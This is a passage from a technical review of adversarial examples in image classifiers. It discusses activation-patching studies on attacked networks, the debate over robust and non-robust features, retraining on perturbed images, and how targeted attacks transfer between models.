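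The attacks also differ in strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the L2 norm. All of them are untargeted, and no activation-copying experiment with a targeted L2 attack on an image classifier appears to have been published. Targeted L2 PGD uses its whole budget, so its results would probably resemble those for Auto-PGD more than those for Carlini and Wagner's method.

### One late filter that restores a fifth

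In a 2024 student paper, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu copied activations in the other direction. They used 256 images and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They attacked each image with L-infinity PGD aimed at a random label, taking ten steps of 0.001. GoogLeNet classified 74.22 per cent of the images correctly before the attack and none after it. Rathi and Yu don't state the budget. They describe the attack as targeted, and some of their experiments depend on choosing the target, but the update rule they print is for an untargeted attack.

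For each attacked image, they restored every convolutional filter to its clean activations, one filter at a time. The standard GoogLeNet has about 7,300 convolutional filters, so the sweep across all the images takes nearly 1.9 million runs.

In the image shown in detail, one filter in the last block had a patch effect of 0.208, while the average over all filters was 0.002. Other images gave similar results, and the best filter's patch effect was on average 0.200 above the mean. One filter out of thousands could thus restore about a fifth of the logit difference.

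An average patch effect of 0.002 per filter adds up to about 15 over 7,300 filters. The total exceeds 1 because the disturbance passes through many layers in turn, so the sum counts the same part of it in more than one layer. Patch effects from different layers therefore can't be treated as shares of a single total.

Rathi and Yu did not find the filter they had hoped for, one that responds to attacks in general. Across the 256 images, 184 different filters came out best. When they attacked a single clean image towards 256 targets, 54 different filters came out best, with an average effect of 0.317 above the mean. When they kept the target fixed and varied the image, there were 87 filters and the average was 0.179. The best filter therefore depends on both the image and the target. The image may matter more, since fixing it gave fewer filters, but that comparison rests on one image and one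 target label.

Of the 256 best filters, 254 were in layer 32 or later of the 57 convolutional layers, and 161 were in the last 15. Late layers have more filters, so some of this would happen by chance. But in the standard GoogLeNet, layer 32 and later contain about 57 per cent of all filters, compared with 99 per cent of the best ones, and the last 15 layers contain about 35 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of the best. The best filters were therefore concentrated in late layers more than chance would explain, though over a third were in layers 32 to 42.

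Restoring several filters together helped only a little more. Rathi and Yu adapted the search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, which starts at the output and works backwards, testing the inputs to each part of the network and dropping those that matter little. Their version dropped every filter with a patch effect below 0.1. The remaining groups of filters, called circuits, restored 0.261 of the logit difference on average. Most had two or three filters, and none had more than 11. The threshold may partly explain the small gain. If 11 filters contributed equally to the full logit difference, each would have an effect of about 0.09, and the search would discard them all.

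For some images, restoring a circuit was enough to bring back the correct label. Under attack, the network classified a picture of a wooden spoon as "ox", and restoring a circuit brought back "wooden spoon" with 99.83 per cent confidence. Rathi and Yu don't report how many labels returned, and we can't tell from the average effect. If the clean and attacked margins are equal and opposite, as in the four-unit example, a copy must restore more than half of the difference to change the label back.

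They also tried to repair the attacked image itself, using PGD to search for a nearby image that gave the best filter its clean activations. All other activations could change with the pixels, so the network's activations were ones that a real image produces. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21.86 per cent, compared with 74.22 per cent on the clean images.

After the repair, 22.66 per cent of the images had the same label as their clean versions, 7.03 per cent still had the attacked label, and about 70 per cent had a third label. Matching one filter therefore usually removed the attacker's class without restoring the original one. Rathi and Yu did not compare this with matching a randomly chosen filter or adding a little random noise, so some of the effect may come from disturbing a fragile perturbation rather than from matching that particular filter.

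### How early channels can break what late filters restore

Rathi and Yu conclude that PGD exploits late filters and that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers. Coppola and Lee found that a few first-layer channels can cause almost all the errors. Both results can hold, because testing whether attacked activations cause errors on a clean image is different from testing whether clean activations restore the correct classification of an attacked one.

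Suppose an attack raises two units, a and b, from 0 to 1 each, and the target's margin depends on ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU sets negative values to zero.

| State | a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One value attacked, one clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One value attacked, one clean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying one attacked value into the clean run leaves the output at 0, while restoring one clean value in the attacked run lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both copies produce the same mixed state, with one value attacked and one clean. Their scores differ because the experimenter compares that state with the clean run in the first case and with the attacked run in the second. Each unit therefore has a patch effect of 0 when its attacked value is copied in and 1 when its clean value is restored. The two restoring effects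 add up to 2, even though the attack changes the output by only 1.

The output here works like an AND gate, since the attack needs both values. An OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), outputs 1 if either value is 1. One attacked value is then enough to break the decision, and restoring only one clean value does not repair it. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to argue that an experimenter who copies one unit at a time in only one direction can miss essential parts of a network.

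For any complete layer that all later computation depends on, copying a set of attacked channels into the clean run gives exactly the same state as restoring all the other channels in the attacked run. Coppola and Lee tried every combination of channels on CIFAR-10, so their results apply to both procedures. Three attacked channels among 13 clean ones left 98 per cent of the images misclassified, so restoring those 13 channels in the attacked run would correct only 2 per cent of the decisions.

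Carlini and Wagner's attack gave nearly the opposite result. Accuracy stayed high until almost every channel came from the attacked image, so restoring a few clean channels must have brought back most of the original decisions. First-layer channels can restore a decision if the attack has only just crossed the decision boundary. By contrast, Rathi and Yu's attacks left GoogLeNet more than 99 per cent confident in the wrong class, at least in the examples they show.

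In GoogLeNet too, restoring the entire first layer would give a patch effect of exactly 1, because the whole attack passes through that layer. But restoring any one of its 64 filters makes little difference while the other 63 keep their attacked values. A late filter has an advantage in this test because its saved value comes from a run in which every earlier layer was clean, so copying it also copies the result of that clean processing. Heimersheim and Nanda call this point crucial for interpreting any experiment that restores clean values.

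A slightly larger example puts the two findings in one network. Suppose that six first-layer channels each go from 0 to 1 under attack, that s is their sum, and that a later unit computes

ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(s − 3).

On the clean image, s is 0 and the unit outputs 0. On the attacked image, s is 6 and the unit outputs 4 − 3 = 1.

- Copying any one or two attacked channels into the clean run leaves the unit at 0.
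- Copying three raises it to 1, the full effect of the attack.
- Restoring one channel in the attacked run leaves it at 1. The experimenter would have to restore four to bring it down to 0.
- Restoring the later unit itself undoes the attack at once.

If the network had five such late units and each contributed a fifth of the margin, restoring one would give a patch effect of 0.2, while restoring any single early channel would give a patch effect of zero. Changing three early channels together would still change the network's decision.

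The example shows that the two studies are compatible, but not that their networks work this way. The studies also differ in the architecture, the images, the choice of target, the score and the number of channels copied. To settle the matter, someone would have to copy activations in both directions at every layer of one network, using the same attacked images and score.

### What a partial effect can mean

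A patch effect of 0.2 means that restoring one filter's clean value moves the logit difference for that image a fifth of the way back to its clean level, while earlier layers and the other filters in the same layer keep their attacked values. The filter may hold a fifth of the evidence for the original class, but the effect could have other explanations.

A copy can also raise the patch effect by damaging the network. Suppose the clean image gives the original class a logit of 11 and the target 1, and the attacked image gives them 1 and 11. If a copy disrupts the later layers until all logits are near 1, the difference between the two classes is 0 and the patch effect is 0.5, although the network no longer recognises anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and recommend checking the logits separately, because a true restoration both raises the original class's logit and lowers the target's.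 Many of Rathi and Yu's repaired images received a third label, which shows that a network can leave the attacker's class without returning to the original one.

Another check is to copy activations from an unrelated image. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, shows why this is needed, using language models that gave a wrong final answer because of a misleading template. Tai argues that a successful copy from a clean run cannot by itself establish that the copied activation carries the recovered content, although researchers often treat it as evidence of this. In Tai's view, the experimenter must also compare copies from different sources. Rathi and Yu report no such comparison. They did test whether each image's best patch effect was significantly above zero, but the largest of several thousand measurements will nearly always be above zero.

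A component that contributes a lot can also show only a small effect if other parts of the network compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backup components made up for about 70 per cent of what a disabled component had contributed, so the measured effect was only about 30 per cent of the true contribution. Neither of the two studies on attacked images tested for this.

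Interactions are harder still to detect when the experimenter copies one unit at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what such experiments must miss. Suppose a unit a feeds a later unit b, and b normally equals ma + c for some constants m and c. If the experimenter changes a, b recomputes and stays on that line. If they change b, a keeps its clean value a₀. The product

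(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in both cases, so single copies reveal nothing about a term of this form in the network's output. Only changing both units together, or changing one while holding the other fixed, can expose it.

Copying activations one unit at a time misses more interactions as the number of units grows. In Kadu and colleagues' analysis of all formulas up to the third degree in an idealised network with linear connections, this method fails to determine three of the ten independent terms with two units, and 40 of the 56 with five. In real language models, it did not miss interactions entirely. But in 171 of 185 test runs, the mean square of the predicted interaction was more than ten times as large when they changed both parts together than when they changed one at a time.

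Such interactions can be small. Kadu and colleagues also measured one directly, between two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent in the median run. A network may therefore be close to additive in places, and there the shares can be read roughly as separate contributions. It would take a similar test to show whether this is true of GoogLeNet's filters.

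An average over images can also hide differences between them. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* reports how often a clean copy of one branch restored the correct decision. The rates for four branches ranged from 41 to 78 per cent when every altered input counted equally. They rose to between 79 and 93 per cent when each original recording had equal weight, because most of the failures came from a few recordings. Similarly, an average patch effect of 0.2 could come from many images that behave alike or from a mixture of very different ones, although Rathi and Yu found a similar spike for every image they tried.

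Probes can find evidence for the original class in the middle layers of an attacked network, and copying activations can also test whether that evidence affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares what can be decoded from activations with what affects the output in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The experiment used an image with two objects and a version with one of them removed. Copying the remaining object's middle-layer activations from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the count from 2 to 1. The activations at that object's position therefore influenced the count, although the object was the same in both images.

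An equivalent test on an attacked classifier would copy only the directions that the probe reads in a middle layer. If replacing the original class's evidence in those directions with the target's hardly changed the logits, the probe would be reading evidence that the classifier doesn't use. Coppola and Lee copied whole channels of the first layer, and Rathi and Yu copied whole filters one at a time, so neither experiment separates what a probe reads from what the next layer uses.

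## What a new classifier learns from attacked images

A retraining experiment that Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2019 directly addresses whether a perturbation that activates a "bed" unit contains something that real beds also have. Copying activations within one network can't answer that question. Unlike most of the experiments on activations, the retraining experiment used targeted PGD under an L2 budget.

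### How they built the training set

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Each training image was then assigned a target class and attacked with 100 steps of PGD against this network, each of length 0.1, within an L2 budget of 0.5. A fresh network was trained on the attacked images alone, labelled with their target classes, and tested on the standard clean test images.

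They chose the targets in two ways. In the random scheme, they drew each target at random from all ten classes, so about one image in ten kept its own class, and the object in an image gave no information about its label. In the fixed scheme, the target was always the class after the image's own in the CIFAR-10 list, so they labelled every cat "deer", every dog "frog" and every truck "aeroplane".

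They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

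The ImageNet column needs careful interpretation because dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 original classes. A classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent if each class contributed equally. Training on fixed targets would not encourage that answer, however, because the dogs in the training set were labelled as something else. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected to check for over-tuning to the original test images, the random scheme gave 55 per cent accuracy and the fixed scheme 44.

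The fixed scheme is the harder test because the new network can easily fit its training set with a rule that gets every clean image wrong. It can recognise the visible object and give it the wrong label, for example by calling cats deer. In the random scheme, the visible object doesn't help the network predict the training label.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how far the network had learned the easy rule by shifting the labels of the clean test images by one class. The network trained on fixed targets matched 16.2 per cent of the shifted labels and 43.7 per cent of the true ones. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would have matched about 6 per cent of the shifted labels. So the visible objects did mislead the network, but the perturbations influenced it more.

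### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than most of the work on activations does. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 if

E[y · f(**x**)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images. It is γ-robustly useful for some γ > 0 if it keeps a correlation with the label under the worst permitted perturbation:

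E[min_**δ** y · f(**x** + **δ**)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness but not the condition for robustness at any γ ≥ 0. For example, a feature with a usefulness of 0.7 that an attacker can shift by 1.4 falls to −0.7 under attack, so it supports the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't penalize such features, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the labels of clean images.

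They also study a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. In this model, a classifier is vulnerable when the data vary much less in some directions than in others. A shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but two standard deviations where it is 0.05. Both shifts use the same amount of the L2 budget, but a classifier that has learned from the data weighs them by how much the data vary in each direction.

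A toy example with two classes shows what the retraining results imply. Suppose there are three features:

- a robust one, with a usefulness of 0.5, which the attack can shift by only 0.02,
- a non-robust one, with a usefulness of 0.7, which the attack can shift by 1.4,
- a quirk, which has no connection with the classes in clean images but which the attacked network happens to use, and which the attack can also shift by 1.4.

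The new classifier weights each feature by its average product with the training label, as a single training step on the paper's simplest loss would. The last column gives the classifier's average score for the correct class on clean images, divided by the length of its weight vector so that the rows are comparable.

| Training set | Weight on robust feature | Weight on non-robust feature | Weight on quirk | Score on clean images |
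|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Random targets, attack shifts the useful features | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fixed targets, attack shifts the useful features | −0.48 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Random targets, attack shifts the quirk | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Fixed targets, attack shifts the quirk | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.45 |

The real networks were well above chance with both random and fixed targets, and the two results were in the order that the table gives for attacks on useful features. If attacks worked only through quirks, the new classifier would be at chance with random targets and below chance with fixed ones. At least part of the perturbation must therefore consist of patterns that clean images of the target class also contain.

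As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained classifier, which relies much less on non-robust features. The new network's accuracy fell to 25.2 per cent with random targets and 5.8 per cent with fixed ones. In the fixed case, its predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to give images the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat. The effect therefore depends on what the attacked model has learned, not only on relabelling and PGD.

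*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variant that uses a targeted attack under an L-infinity budget. The attack pushed cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck", and the training set contained no cat pictures. The trained network still recognised clean cats, which it can only have learned from perturbations added to pictures of other things. It failed on clean frogs, which it tended to call trucks, because the missing cat pictures were the ones that would have carried frog perturbations.

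### Can a dataset carry robustness?

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets that contained, as far as possible, only the features used by one chosen classifier. To make each example, they altered a randomly chosen image until the classifier's activations just before the logits matched those for a second image, then gave it the second image's label. They built one set with an adversarially trained classifier and another with an ordinary one, then used ordinary training to fit a new classifier to each set.

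| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under L2 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.25% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on the ordinary classifier's features | 87.68% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on the robust classifier's features | 85.40% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.83% | 70.90% |

So changing only the data can make an ordinarily trained network partly robust, though the network reached less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gave. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack to test a network trained on a similar dataset and measured 18.93 per cent robust accuracy at the same L2 budget. They conclude that the data alone can't account for vulnerability. This is compatible with the relabelling result, which requires only that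 some of the vulnerability comes from useful patterns in the data.

### Leakage in the random scheme

A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly but can't reverse it. In the random scheme, the robust features start out uncorrelated with the labels, so even a slight shift gives the new network a correct association to learn. In the toy example, the weight of 0.02 reflects this association.

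Goh (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took ten features, one for each class, from a robust linear classifier. He could verify the robustness of these features exactly for L2 perturbations of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear model on the relabelled images using only these features. The model classified 23.5 per cent of clean test images correctly when the targets were random, but only 6.81 per cent, which is below chance, when they were fixed.

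Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3, so robust features alone can account for about a quarter of the network's accuracy above the 10 per cent chance level in the random scheme. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a deep network might extract more than a linear one. But he checked robustness only up to half of the attack's budget, so some of his features may not be robust to the full attack.

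Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed scheme partly with this problem in mind. Robust features there point to the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't change that. Goh agrees that the 43.7 per cent figure is better supported. It is the better figure to cite as evidence for non-robust features, even though the 63.3 per cent is higher.

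### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without conveying anything about the target class. He trained ten extra networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data as the attacked network f. His attack minimises

L(f, **x**, t) + average over i of L(f_i, **x**, y),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, t the target and y the true class. The perturbation has to make f report the target while the other ten networks still see the original class. Patterns that all the networks have learned from the data can't satisfy both demands, so the attack has to use whatever is peculiar to f.

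The attack succeeded on f in 99.3 per cent of cases under an L2 budget of 2.5, but transferred to a newly trained network in only 1.7 per cent. Nakkiran then repeated the retraining experiment with fixed targets.

| Attack | Norm and budget | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
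| Ordinary PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on images from Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned the easy rule and almost nothing else, as in the last row of the toy example. He concludes that ordinary PGD finds features, but that there are also many bugs.

His L2 budget was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues. He mentions a variant that works well for small budgets but gives no figures for it, so it is unclear how many such bugs exist within a budget of 0.5. The second part of his objective also rewards perturbations that strengthen the original class. Part of the 70.8 per cent may therefore come from dog patterns added to pictures of dogs labelled "frog", and not only from the absence of frog patterns. Repeating the test with random targets would help separate these effects, because the new network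 should perform at chance if the perturbations carry no class information.

Nakkiran also gives a case in which the data have no fragile patterns. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it and withstand L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. But when a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

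Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant only that standard attacks exploit useful features at least in part, not that all attacks do, and that removing bugs from models will therefore not make attacks disappear. They add that an attack whose images neither fool other models nor help a new classifier learn supports their view that both effects have a common cause.

Another part of their reply is weaker. They argue that if PGD only leaked a little class information by accident, networks trained on fixed targets would mostly follow the visible objects, whereas theirs followed the perturbations, by 43.7 to 16.2 per cent. Nakkiran's run of ordinary PGD under L2 also favoured the perturbations, but only narrowly. Under L-infinity the result is reversed, with 23.7 per cent for the true labels and 40.4 per cent for the shifted ones. Whether a network mostly follows the perturbations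 or the objects evidently depends on the attack and the network.

### Disputes over the word "feature"

Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) constructs such a feature by adding a useless, fragile term to a useful, robust feature. The sum meets the definition because it predicts the class and is easy to disrupt, even though its useful part is robust.

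Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits features that mix a useful term with a useless one, but argue that such features can't explain the experiment's result. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless term. With fixed targets, a new network would then learn to associate the useful term with the wrong class and fail on clean images. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

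Eric Wallace objected in the same discussion that the new network may just be distilling the old one, learning to imitate it from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be recovering the old weights. If it is copying the old network's features, they say, that is exactly their hypothesis. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on such labels learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. I see little left to dispute, since copied features that did not help classify clean images could not have produced 43.7 per cent.

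*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises a different objection, about the line between robust and non-robust features. It argues that non-robust features often respond to the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a small pattern that looks like noise by itself may be linked to one that people recognise, and perturbations may be less alien than they appear.

### Other ways of learning from the same images

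In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They trained a supervised network and three networks that learn from images without labels. Of these three, one learns to match altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), one to fill in hidden patches (masked image modelling) and one to remove added noise (a diffusion model). They then trained a linear probe on each network's output or internal activations and divided the probe's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on ordinary images.

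On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with the supervised network but only 0.141 with the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

Their training images were the kind that Ilyas and colleagues made by matching the activations of an ordinary supervised classifier, not the relabelled attacked images. Each picture in that set still looks mostly like the unrelated image it started from, so a network that learns to fill in hidden patches gains a lot from modelling the visible picture and very little from modelling faint changes to it. It may fail to learn patterns that carry class information simply because its task doesn't reward them. The results still show that the usefulness of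 these patterns depends on the training task, so there is reason to expect weaker transfer to networks trained in another way.

### When learning from perturbations provably works

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved for a simple network that a perturbation can contain information about the whole training set. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes, and its training images **x**_n are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, its answer for an image **z** is the sign of

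F(**z**) = Σ_n λ_n y_n (**x**_n · **z**),

where the λ_n are positive weights. In effect, the network compares **z** with every training image and adds up their labels, weighted by similarity. The gradient of F is Σ_n λ_n y_n **x**_n, so the best L2 perturbation is a faint blend of all the training images, with a plus sign for those of the target class and a minus sign for the others.

If a second network trains on the attacked images with target labels t_n, its answer is the sign of

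Σ_n λ′_n t_n (**x**_n · **z**) / Σ_n λ′_n  +  ε F(**z**) / ‖Σ_n λ_n y_n **x**_n‖₂.

The sum on the left comes from the visible pictures and their misleading labels. The term with ε comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the original network's output. With random targets, the pictures' contributions to the sum largely cancel. For a test image slightly similar to all N training images, the sum grows no faster than d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the perturbation term grows like d/√N. With enough training images, the perturbation term outweighs the sum, and the second network classifies the test image as the first does. The exceptions are test images that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

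The condition on the training images is hard to meet, because at most 3,072 non-zero vectors with 3,072 entries can be mutually perpendicular, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem for random targets also doesn't cover fixed targets. For fixed targets, Kumano and colleagues have to assume that ordinary classifiers rely only on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to test.

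*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, drops the requirement that images be perpendicular. It covers any data distribution and a standard one-step gradient attack of any L2 length. The perturbation again points along a weighted sum of the training images, apart from a remainder of limited size. The two networks provably agree on a test image if two formulas, one for each network, give values that have the same sign and are far enough from zero.

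The proof doesn't show that the signs match for real photographs. It also requires a hidden layer whose width grows at least with the square of the number of pixel values, so that the weights hardly move during training, though about 100 hidden units were enough in experiments on Gaussian data. The theory doesn't cover deep networks such as ResNets, whose internal features change substantially during training.

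*Feature Purification* (2020) supports this view with a proof. For certain two-class data, a two-layer network trained on clean images learns features that generalise well but are not robust. In that setting, a shortage of training images can't explain the network's vulnerability.

### Why accuracy stays below that of ordinary training

Repeating the experiment shows that the gap between 43.7 or 63.3 per cent and the usual 95.3 doesn't measure the part of a classifier's accuracy that comes from features other than non-robust ones. In their first 2024 paper, Kumano and colleagues used a different network, WideResNet-28-10, and excluded each image's own class from the random targets.

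| Images | L2 budget | Random targets | Fixed targets | Perturbations added to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments used a six-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the random-target figure is almost 14 points higher than in 2019 at the same budget, while the fixed-target figure is about the same. The gap between the two figures therefore depends partly on how well a particular network and training procedure pick up a faint signal.

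The small budget must also account for some of the lost accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues matched an ordinary classifier's activations without any L2 budget, a new network trained on the resulting images reached 87.68 per cent accuracy. With fixed targets, the misleading objects reduce accuracy further. They directly explain the 16.2 per cent of test images that received the shifted label, but about another 40 per cent received a different wrong label.

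The last column of the table shows that the image being perturbed also matters. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new network still learned something about the classes from perturbations added to random noise. On CIFAR-10 it learned nothing from them, perhaps because what a network learns from noise doesn't carry over to photographs. When the attack could change at most 150 pixels per photograph, by any amount, the new network still reached 54.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 16.8 per cent with fixed ones.

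A perturbation of length 0.5 therefore carries real but incomplete information about its target class, and how much of that information a second network recovers depends on the network. The same should be true of a network that only has to classify the attacked image.

### Work since 2025

Recent papers have mostly changed the scope of the dispute. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images and adapts the definition to many classes. Under this definition, a feature for class c is non-robust if an attack can make it correlate with another class instead. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* sides with Nakkiran, arguing that the 2019 theory does not account for such bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* looks for the cause of adversarial examples in features that overlap inside the network.

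*Natural Jammers* (October 2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which robustly trained classifiers do better than ordinary ones. It attributes the ordinary classifiers' errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. A feature can be useful on average, as the 2019 definition requires, and still mislead a classifier on particular unmodified images.

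## How often attacked images fool other models

The retraining experiments show that a new network can learn something true about a target class from perturbations computed on another network. A network trained on ordinary photographs should then already respond to some of the same patterns, so an image attacked on one network should sometimes fool another. How often it does depends on whether any error counts or only the one the attacker chose. Errors of any kind have been common since the earliest tests on ImageNet, but the chosen error was long so rare that targeted attacks had a reputation for not transferring.

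### Any error and the chosen error

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues measured both outcomes on five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and hand-picked targets that had little to do with them, such as "sea lion" for a pug. The attack lowered the target's cross-entropy over 100 steps, without a fixed budget. Its perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 of the 255 brightness levels. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an L2 length of about 35, nearly twelve times the usual budget of 3.

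The network used to compute the attacked images assigned all of them to their target class, but the other four networks did so for between 0 and 4 per cent. Untargeted attacks of about the same size fooled the other networks far more often, leaving them 5 to 39 per cent accurate.

Perturbation size affects transfer even in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations of less than 2 brightness levels still fooled the attacked model but transferred poorly. The usual L2 budget on ImageNet is about 2 levels per value, so attacks within it probably transfer at much lower rates than those published for larger perturbations.

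Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, reported both outcomes for the same attacked images. They also gave each rate for only the images where the attack had worked on the attacked model, because a perturbation that fails there has little effect to transfer. All their attacks were targeted and took ten steps under an L-infinity budget of 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels. The receiving model was ResNet-50 in each case shown here.

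| Attacked model and data | Attack | Any error | Chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 61.3% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | sign attack with momentum | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | feature matching | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 58.9% | 36.6% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | feature matching | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | PGD | 25.2% | 0.9% |
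| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | feature matching | 80.6% | 2.6% |

The 0.9 per cent for PGD on ImageNet is low but well above chance. With random targets, one in 999 errors unrelated to the target would still land on it, which is about 0.025 per cent of the images. PGD's rate was about 37 times that. On CIFAR-10, chance would give 6.8 per cent and PGD reached 35.8 per cent. Some of the push towards the target therefore carries over on both datasets, but on ImageNet it is rarely strong enough to decide the label.

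### Why the chosen class is harder to reach

To cause any error, an attack only has to make some other class score higher than the original, but to cause the chosen error, it has to make the target score higher than every other class. Suppose two networks both give a clean image logits of 5 for the original class, 1 for the target, and 3.6 for a third class that resembles the original. On the attacked model, the perturbation lowers the original class's logit to 1 and raises the target's to 6. On the receiving model, it has only part of that effect.

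| Share of the effect that carries over | Original class | Target class | Third class | Class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | target |
| 60% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | target |
| 45% | 3.2 | 3.25 | 3.6 | third |
| 30% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | original |

If between 35 and 52 per cent of the attack's effect carries over, the receiving model misclassifies the image, but not as the target class. ImageNet has many similar classes, so a third class often scores nearly as high as the original.

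The example assumes that the same share carries over for both logits, which favours the attacker. The perturbation lowers the original class's logit by disrupting evidence that is in the picture, and two accurate networks probably rely on much of the same evidence. But to raise the target's logit in both networks, it has to add patterns that both count towards "sea lion" in a picture that contains no sea lion. Geometrically, the receiving model's boundary with that one class must lie in the direction of the perturbation, and near enough for the perturbation to cross it. Inkawhich and colleagues explicitly assume for their attack that the target class's region has the same orientation, relative to the clean image, in both networks.

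Liu and colleagues plotted the decision regions of five networks for one photograph of an anemone fish. They recorded each network's label at every point on a flat slice through the space of images, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The boundaries around the correct class nearly coincided across the networks, which helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer. But no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on the slice, so an attack confined to it could not reach most target labels.

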